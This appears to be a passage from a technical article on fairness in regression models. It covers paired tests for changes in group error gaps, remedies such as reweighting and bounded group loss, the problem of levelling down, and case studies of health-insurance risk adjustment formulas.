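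Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that each outcome occurs equally often with each value of the feature. They also find that removal can make a model rely more on other spurious features. Their experiments with nonlinear classifiers of toxic comments and face photographs gave results consistent with the theory. They propose a form of self-training, in which a model learns partly from predictions on unlabeled data, and report that it removed the spurious feature's influence without lowering overall accuracy.

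A change can also reduce the gap between two groups while making things worse for combinations of groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined methods for reducing gaps in classifiers. In 69.9% of the cases where a gap by race or sex shrank by at least one percentage point, either the gap among combined groups grew or the accuracy of the worst-served combined group fell. The rate ranged from 29.6% for a method that changed the training data to 94.2% for one that adjusted decision cutoffs after training. Combined groups are small, so chance would produce some of these losses, and the results may not carry over to regression. The findings are still a good reason to compare the errors of combined groups before and after a change.

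### Testing a change in the gap

A change in the gap needs its own interval, because the old and new gaps' intervals can overlap even when the gap has clearly changed. Suppose a test set has 1,800 people from the larger group and 200 from the smaller one, and the new model lowers the larger group's mean squared error from 10 to 8 but raises the smaller group's from 20 to 22. If the residuals are roughly normal, the 95% interval is 6.0 to 14.0 for the old gap of 10 and 9.7 to 18.3 for the new gap of 14. These intervals overlap widely, so an analyst who compared only them might conclude that the gap hasn't clearly changed.

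That conclusion would ignore the fact that both models made predictions for the same people. Someone whose salary is hard to predict usually has a large error under both models. Subtracting one squared error from the other for each person removes much of this shared variation. The variance of the change in a group's error is

old variance + new variance − 2 × correlation × old standard error × new standard error

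where the variances are the squared standard errors of the two group errors, and the correlation is between the two models' squared residuals. If the correlation is 0.9 in both groups, the intervals become much narrower:

| | Change | 95% interval, ignoring the pairing | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group's error | −2 | −2.8 to −1.2 | −2.3 to −1.7 |
| Smaller group's error | +2 | −3.8 to 7.8 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
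| Overall MSE | −1.6 | −2.6 to −0.6 | −1.9 to −1.3 |
| Gap | +4 | −1.9 to 9.9 | 2.1 to 5.9 |

The paired intervals show that the gap grew and that the smaller group's error probably rose. The same test set measures the change in overall MSE about six times as precisely as the change in the gap, which is why people so often choose the model with the lower average error.

With heavy-tailed errors, the paired bootstrap is a better way to get these intervals. It works like the bootstrap for a single gap, except that each person is resampled together with their squared residuals from both models. For each resample, the analyst calculates both models' group errors and gaps, then subtracts the old model's values from the new model's. The gaps should keep their signs, because taking absolute values distorts the results when one of the gaps is close to zero.

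To show that a group is no worse off, the analyst should decide beforehand how large an increase in its error would be tolerable, such as 5% of the old error, and check that the whole interval for the increase lies below that limit. A nonsignificant increase isn't enough. For the smaller group in the example, 5% is an increase of 1, so model 3 would clearly fail. With only 200 people, even a model that left the group's error at 20 would fail, because its interval would run from roughly −1.8 to 1.8. Testing more people from that group would narrow the interval.

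If the developer has tried many models and picked the one with the smallest gap on the test set, part of that model's advantage is luck, and measuring how much requires a fresh test set. The paired bootstrap compares two trained models rather than the methods that produced them, so it leaves out the shifts from the training sample that Fallah and colleagues describe. To find out whether a new method tends to widen the gap, a developer has to train both methods on the same resampled training sets and compare the gaps each time.

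## Reducing a gap and what it costs

The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause. Giving the model better information can lower everyone's error, but changing only how much each group counts usually shifts error from one group to another.

The earlier job-performance example shows the difference. The best slope for predicting performance from a test score is 1 for group A (90% of people) and 3 for group B. Performance varies randomly around each group's line with a variance of 1.

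| | Group A | Group B | Overall MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slope for everyone, lowest overall MSE | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 | 3.2 |
| Add a feature that explains half the random variation | 0.54 | 3.74 | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| Let each group have its own slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Give both groups equal total weight in training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Limit each group's error to 3.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.45 | 2 |

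The last two remedies necessarily raise the overall MSE, because 1.36 is the lowest value possible with a single slope and this one feature. Better features, more data and a more flexible model are therefore worth trying first.

### Better features

New features can reduce a gap that comes from noise. With enough training data and a flexible model, an extra feature can't raise either group's error, because the model can make the same predictions without it. Its effect on the gap depends on which group's outcomes it helps predict more. In the example, a feature that explains half the random variation in group B alone reduces the gap from 3.2 to 2.7, while one that does so in group A alone widens it to 3.7, even though neither group's average error rises.

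A developer who wants to close a gap should look for features that supply information the model lacks about the higher-error group. When training data is limited, each extra feature also adds variance, so the developer needs to check both groups' errors on held-out data.

### More data from the higher-error group

Collecting more examples from a group helps when the group's error comes from variance. It can also shift a shared model's fit toward that group. If the developer in the example collects data until group B makes up half the training set, the best single slope rises from 1.2 to 2. Group B's error falls from 4.24 to 2, but group A's rises from 1.04 to 2. Since group B is still 10% of the people the model serves, the overall MSE rises to 2.

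Two recent studies of classifiers found that adding data for a group doesn't reliably improve results for that group. These findings may not fully apply to regression.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Raising a group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that group. For Black patients, the best choice of added data raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

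Some of this variation is probably due to chance. About 5% of that hospital's patients were in the "Other" category, or roughly 21 people in a test set of 400, so one changed prediction moves the group's accuracy by almost 5 points. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

Adding data tended to help when it brought a group's share of positive predictions closer to the true share. The equivalent in regression is a mean residual closer to zero. Tan and colleagues recommend combining well-chosen data with recalibration, which adjusts the predictions after training. Their averages only partly support this. Recalibration improved the best result for White and "Other" patients but not for Black patients, and with the worst choice of data it increased the loss for "Other" patients from 3.4 points to 13.0.

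Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of data fixed and varied its composition. They first trained models on a random sample, then trained them further on 11 datasets in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100%. Including X-rays of older patients in this second stage did not change a chest X-ray model's accuracy for those patients. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second stage included no images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor a model's poor initial accuracy on that group consistently predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

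Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If it represents them similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. The first stage of training had already included all the groups, so their results don't show that a group's data is useless. They do suggest running a small trial before paying to collect a lot more data. A developer can retrain the model without half of a group's existing data and measure how much the error for that group rises.

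### A more flexible model

A more flexible model helps when the gap comes from model bias. In the example, fitting a separate slope for each group lowers both groups' errors and closes the gap. If the developer can't use group membership, adding a feature that explains why the slopes differ, such as the type of job, may do the same.

Making a model more flexible increases its variance, and a small group may not have enough data to support its own slope. The added flexibility can also widen the gap if it mainly captures patterns in the larger group. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, trained a machine-learning model on the same data as the formula that adjusts payments in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. They judged its accuracy partly by R² on the logarithm of costs.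 A good fit in logarithms doesn't guarantee correct average payments in dollars, so anyone adopting such a model would still need to check each group's mean residual.

### Reweighted training

Reweighting multiplies each person's squared residual by a chosen number before the model minimizes the total. Giving someone a weight of 9 has the same effect on the fit as including nine copies of their data.

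Reweighting can lower both the overall MSE and the gap when the training set's mix of groups differs from that of the people the model will serve. Suppose group B makes up 2% of the training data but 10% of the people served. The fitted slope is then 1.04, and the model has an overall MSE of 1.39 and a gap of 3.84 on the people served. Raising group B's weight to 10% lowers these to 1.36 and 3.2. Any further increase in the weight narrows the gap but raises overall MSE.

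Large weights also make the fit depend on a few people. With 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, giving the groups equal total weight means counting each person in group B 9 times as much as each person in group A. A weighted average of these 1,000 people is then only about as precise as an unweighted average of 360. Reweighting matters less when the model is flexible enough to fit each group's pattern separately, because it can then fit one group well without fitting the other worse.

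### Finding the weights for a limit on each group's error

Choosing weights by hand takes trial and error. Agarwal and colleagues automate it for bounded group loss, the rule that every group's error must stay below a limit ζ. They combine the overall error and the limits into one quantity:

overall MSE + sum over groups of λₐ × (group a's MSE − ζ)

Here λₐ is an extra weight on group a. For given weights, the model that minimizes this quantity is an ordinary weighted regression in which each person in group a counts 1/n + λₐ/nₐ, where n is the number of people in the training data and nₐ the number in group a. The algorithm repeats these steps:

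1. Fit the weighted regression with the current extra weights.
2. Calculate each group's error. Raise the group's extra weight if the error is above ζ and lower it if the error is below.
3. Average the models and weights from all rounds so far. Stop when changing either would improve the result by no more than a set tolerance.
4. Check whether the averaged model meets the limits, within a small tolerance. If it doesn't, report that no acceptable model exists.

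Agarwal and colleagues start with the same extra weight on every group, update the weights by multiplication and cap their total. The table uses a simpler rule from Diana and colleagues, who solve the same problem by starting the extra weights at zero and adding a fraction of each group's error above a limit. In the table, the limit is 3.25 and the fraction is a tenth.

| Round | Extra weight on group B | Slope | Group A's error | Group B's error |
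|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 3.68 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 0.166 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 3.38 |
| Eventually | 0.200 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

In round 1, group B's error is 0.99 above the limit, so its extra weight rises by 0.099. Group A's extra weight stays at zero because its error never reaches the limit.

The averaged model is a random mixture that picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction, so two identical people can get different predictions. A developer can avoid this by averaging the models' predictions instead, which never raises a group's squared error. If the mixture uses slopes of 1.2 and 1.8 equally often, group B's error is 3.34. Using their average, a fixed slope of 1.5, lowers it to 3.25.

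With a limit below 2, the algorithm would find no acceptable model, because no single slope keeps both errors that low. The model is too rigid here, since a separate slope for each group would bring both errors down to 1. Such a failure therefore doesn't always call for more data or better features.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best achievable overall error. However, the guarantee is weakest for small groups, because a group's error on new people can exceed its limit by more when the training data includes fewer people from that group. Their experiments tested only statistical parity, so they don't show how well the method works for bounded group loss in practice.

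Limiting one group's error can still raise another's. In the job example, the limit of 3.25 lowers group B's error from 4.24 to 3.25 but raises group A's from 1.04 to 1.25.

### Minimizing the worst error or forcing equal errors

A developer who doesn't know what limit to set can minimize the worst-group error instead. Diana and colleagues start with weights equal to the groups' shares of the data. In each round, they fit a weighted regression, then multiply each group's weight by a number that grows with that group's error. The final model is again a random mixture of the fitted models. With errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their theory requires about 460 rounds to get within 0.05 of the lowest possible worst-group error for ten groups. The groups may overlap, and the model doesn't need group membership as a feature.

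In the job example, this gives a slope of 2 and an error of 2 in each group. Allowing a higher worst-group error can reduce error elsewhere. If the limit rises from 2 to 2.44, the best slope is 1.8, group A's error falls to 1.64 and the overall MSE falls to 1.72.

Forcing groups to have equal errors is mathematically harder than setting an upper limit on each group's error. Standard solvers require that a blend of two acceptable models also be acceptable, which holds for an upper limit but not for equality. Suppose a model has one adjustable number x, and the two groups' errors are 1 + x² and 1 + 2x² − x. The errors are equal at x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 0.5, halfway between, they are 1.25 and 1.

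Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, solve this by breaking the problem into a series of easier ones. Their method works as follows in the job example:

1. Find group A's error under its own best model, which is 1, and under group B's best model, which is 5. The equal error must lie between them.
2. Take the midpoint, 3, as a limit on group A's error, and minimize group B's error under that limit. The result is 1.34.
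3. Group B's error is below the limit, so the limit is looser than it needs to be. Search between 1 and 3 next. If group B's error had been above the limit, the search would have moved to the upper half.
4. Keep halving the range until it is narrow enough. Here it closes in on 2.

If the developer permits a small gap, the method runs twice, letting a different group have the higher error each time. It then keeps the model with the lower overall error.

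The proof assumes that neither group has the higher error under its own best model. Then the best equal-error model is also the model with the lowest worst-group error. If one group had the higher error under the model with the lowest worst-group error, the developer could reduce that error by moving toward that group's own best model. Equalizing errors and minimizing worst-group error lead to different models when one group is so hard to predict that it has the higher error even under its own best model.

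Khalili and colleagues tested the method on the first-year grades of 18,285 White and 1,282 Black law students. Tightening the permitted gap from 0.1 to 0 reduced the average gap on test data from 0.135 to 0.070 and raised the overall MSE from 0.856 to 0.919. They don't report each group's error, but because White students make up 93% of the data, these figures imply that White students' error rose by at least about 0.05. It is unclear whether Black students' error fell, because the gaps are averages of absolute values and don't show which group had the higher error.

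### Levelling down

Suppose the MSE is 8 for the majority and 20 for a 10% minority, so the overall MSE is 9.2. A developer could close the gap by adding random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of 12 to the majority's predictions. This would raise the majority's MSE to 20, but the overall MSE would also rise to 20, and the minority's predictions would be no better. Closing a gap this way is called levelling down, and it is the main objection to requiring strict equality between groups.

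Diana and colleagues show that careful developers can face this problem too. One way to find the best equal-error model is to first minimize the highest group error, then deliberately worsen the predictions for every group with a lower error until all the errors match. If the second step is needed, it makes some groups worse off without helping any others.

Few papers defend strict equality against this objection. Even Khalili and colleagues claim only that equal errors may suit some situations, not that they are better than other criteria. A defender can repeat the earlier argument that the rule gives developers a continuing reason to improve predictions for the minority, but that argument holds only if improvement is possible and easier than making predictions for the majority worse.

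A stronger reply is that levelling down can help people who are competing for something. Suppose a college admits the applicants with the highest predicted scores, and 10% of applicants belong to a minority group. True scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both the majority and the minority. The predictions are calibrated and normally distributed, and they explain 75% of the variance for the majority (an MSE of 25) and 25% for the minority (an MSE of 75). The cutoff starts at 60, and the number of places stays fixed when the predictions change.

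| | Majority admitted | Minority admitted | Average true score of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE of 25 and 75 | 12.4% | 2.3% | 64 |
| MSE of 75 in both groups | 11.4% | 11.4% | 58 |
| MSE of 25 in both groups | 11.4% | 11.4% | 65 |

Few of the minority's predictions reach the cutoff because they stay close to 50. Making the majority's predictions equally uninformative raises the minority's admission rate fivefold, so levelling down does help some people here. But the college then admits much weaker students on average, and improving the minority's predictions achieves the same admission rates without that loss. This defence of levelling down also fails when people aren't competing for anything.

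### A penalty on the groups that lag behind

In December 2025, Hu and colleagues proposed a one-sided penalty to bring lagging groups up to the level of the best one and avoid what they call "fairness by suppression". During training, they take the lowest group error as a reference and square the largest difference between it and any other group's error. With errors of 8, 11 and 20, the penalty is (20 − 8)² = 144.

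The formula alone doesn't ensure this. With two groups, the penalty is the squared gap, so raising the lower error reduces it just as lowering the higher one does. In the earlier version of the job example where group B's random variation has a variance of 6, a slope of 3 gives group A an error of 5 and group B an error of 6, which is the lowest group B's error can be. The penalty is 1, and a slope of 3.25 would remove it by raising both errors to 6.06.

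The penalty is one-sided only if training treats the reference as a fixed number when it calculates how to adjust the model. The penalty would then stop changing the slope at 3, because no small change from there would lower group B's error. This doesn't fully protect the best-served group, since changing a shared slope to help group B can still raise group A's error.

Hu and colleagues calculate the group errors on small batches of training data, where chance makes the lowest error look too low and the highest too high, so the penalty partly responds to random differences. They tested the complete method, which has several other components, on tasks that included predicting emotion from photographs of faces. Compared with a method without a fairness penalty, the largest difference between men's and women's cumulative distributions of predictions fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percentage points,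 and a measure of agreement with the true values rose slightly, from 69.3 to 69.6. Neither measure is a group MSE, so these results don't show whether the penalty avoided levelling down.

### Paying insurers for mental health care

A developer can sometimes greatly reduce a subgroup's error gap with little loss of overall accuracy, as the payment formulas that Zink and Rose studied show. They used a random sample of 100,000 Americans with private insurance. The formulas predicted each person's medical spending in 2016 from age, sex and 62 groups of diagnoses from 2015.

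People with mental health and substance use disorders made up 13.8% of the sample. Spending on them averaged $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Ordinary least squares underpredicted their spending by $1,872. One likely cause is that the formula's diagnosis groups cover only some of these disorders. Those groups alone would have identified only 2.6% of the sample as having one.

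Zink and Rose measured fairness in four ways:

- The group's mean residual shows the underpayment per person.
- The difference in mean residuals compares the group with everyone else.
- The predictive ratio divides the group's predicted spending by its actual spending.
- The covariance between group membership and the residual equals the difference in mean residuals multiplied by the two groups' shares, so it adds little new information.

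They chose these measures because the group really does cost more, so requiring statistical parity would worsen the underpayment.

They compared ordinary least squares with five alternatives. Two add a penalty to the sum of squared residuals, one on the squared difference in mean residuals and the other on the group's mean residual. The other three add constraints. The average constraint makes the group's average prediction equal its average spending, and the weighted constraint only partly closes the gap between them. The covariance constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the residual. The table shows each method at its fairest setting. Positive residuals mean underpayment.

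| Method | Mean residual, group | Mean residual, everyone else | Predictive ratio, group | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | +$1,872 | −$293 | 0.837 | 12.9% |
| Penalty on squared difference | +$1,208 | −$188 | 0.895 | 12.8% |
| Weighted constraint | +$411 | −$62 | 0.964 | 12.6% |
| Penalty on mean residual | +$232 | −$34 | 0.980 | 12.5% |
| Average or covariance constraint | +$46 | −$4 | 0.996 | 12.4% |

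The best methods removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by half a percentage point, equivalent to a rise of about 0.6% in overall MSE. The average constraint holds exactly on the training data, but these figures come from held-out data, so $46 of the underpayment remains. The money came from lowering payments for people without these disorders, for whom the original formula overpaid by $293 on average.

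A penalty that is too strong can make the formula overpay for the group, because the penalty on the mean residual isn't squared and keeps rewarding higher payments after the underpayment is gone. This happened when Zink and Rose doubled the penalty's strength from the setting in the table, and R² fell to 11.9%. Tripling it reduced R² to 9%.

The loss in overall fit may not be small everywhere. In simulations where the regression had the wrong form or lacked relevant features, the average and covariance constraints often performed poorly, while the penalty on the mean residual still worked well. The constraints also correct only the group's average. They raise payments for particular diagnoses, such as schizophrenia, where the payment rose by 180%. The formula could still underpay for people whose disorder isn't among its diagnosis groups while overpaying for others. Zink and Rose don't report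 how the correction was distributed within the group, or the group's MSE.

*The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* describes the natural approach as adding features that identify an underpaid group. This isn't always wise. For example, paying more for people with high past spending rewards insurers for spending more. *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets* describes studies in which a constraint corrected payments for such groups without using past spending as a feature. The Dutch formula for 2024 includes a constraint that makes average predicted and actual spending equal for a chosen group, according to *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research*. The review also notes that R² falls more when a constraint moves the coefficients further from their original values.

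### When the goal isn't zero error

*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) uses similar methods for a different purpose. It studies 4.4 million people in the traditional program, whose claims the government uses to set payments to private Medicare plans. A formula close to the current one already paid more for most minority groups than was spent on their care. But that spending may be low because these groups have less access to care, so matching payments to it could preserve the disadvantage.

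Reitsma and colleagues therefore estimated how much more each group would spend if it had the same access to and use of care as White people of similar age, health and location, and added that amount to the group's payments. The last column is the original mean residual minus that amount.

| | Original mean residual | Added payment | New mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | +$448 | $300 | +$148 |
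| Asian or Pacific Islander | −$1,513 | $604 | −$2,117 |
| Black | −$691 | $518 | −$1,209 |
| Hispanic | −$1,088 | $513 | −$1,601 |

For three of the four groups, the mean residual moves further from zero. In an audit against recorded spending, this would appear as a larger error, even though the change is deliberate.

There were two methods for trying to reach the targets. A constrained regression changed the payments for particular diagnoses, which also affected people outside the targeted groups. The other method added a fixed amount for each member of a targeted group and subtracted about $68 for each White person. Each method lowered R² from 12.7% by less than 0.1 percentage points.

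R² drops only slightly because individual spending varies so much that the overall MSE is about 300 million squared dollars. Changing Black people's mean residual from −$691 to −$1,209 adds only about 1 million to their MSE. A change in average payments can therefore matter a great deal to insurers and patients while hardly affecting R², so a stable R² is no evidence that the new payments are right. Reitsma and colleagues say that policymakers should set the targets after broad consultation, and that other policies would have to ensure that insurers spend the extra money on reducing disparities.

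### What to report

Suppose two methods each reduce the gap from 12 to 4, starting from the group errors in the levelling-down example.

| | Majority, 90% | Minority, 10% | Overall MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 20 | 9.2 | 12 |
| Method 1 | 7 | 11 | 7.4 | 4 |
| Method 2 | 16 | 20 | 16.4 | 4 |

Method 1 lowers the error for both groups, while method 2 doubles the majority's error and leaves the minority's unchanged. A report that gives only the gap makes them look equally good. Reports should state each group's size and its error before and after the change, with an interval for the change in each error. They should also give the mean residuals, because a method can correct an average underestimate without making individual predictions much more accurate, as in the insurance case.

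The developer should also report the limit, weight or penalty strength and how they chose it. If they used the test set to choose it, they should report errors on a new test set.
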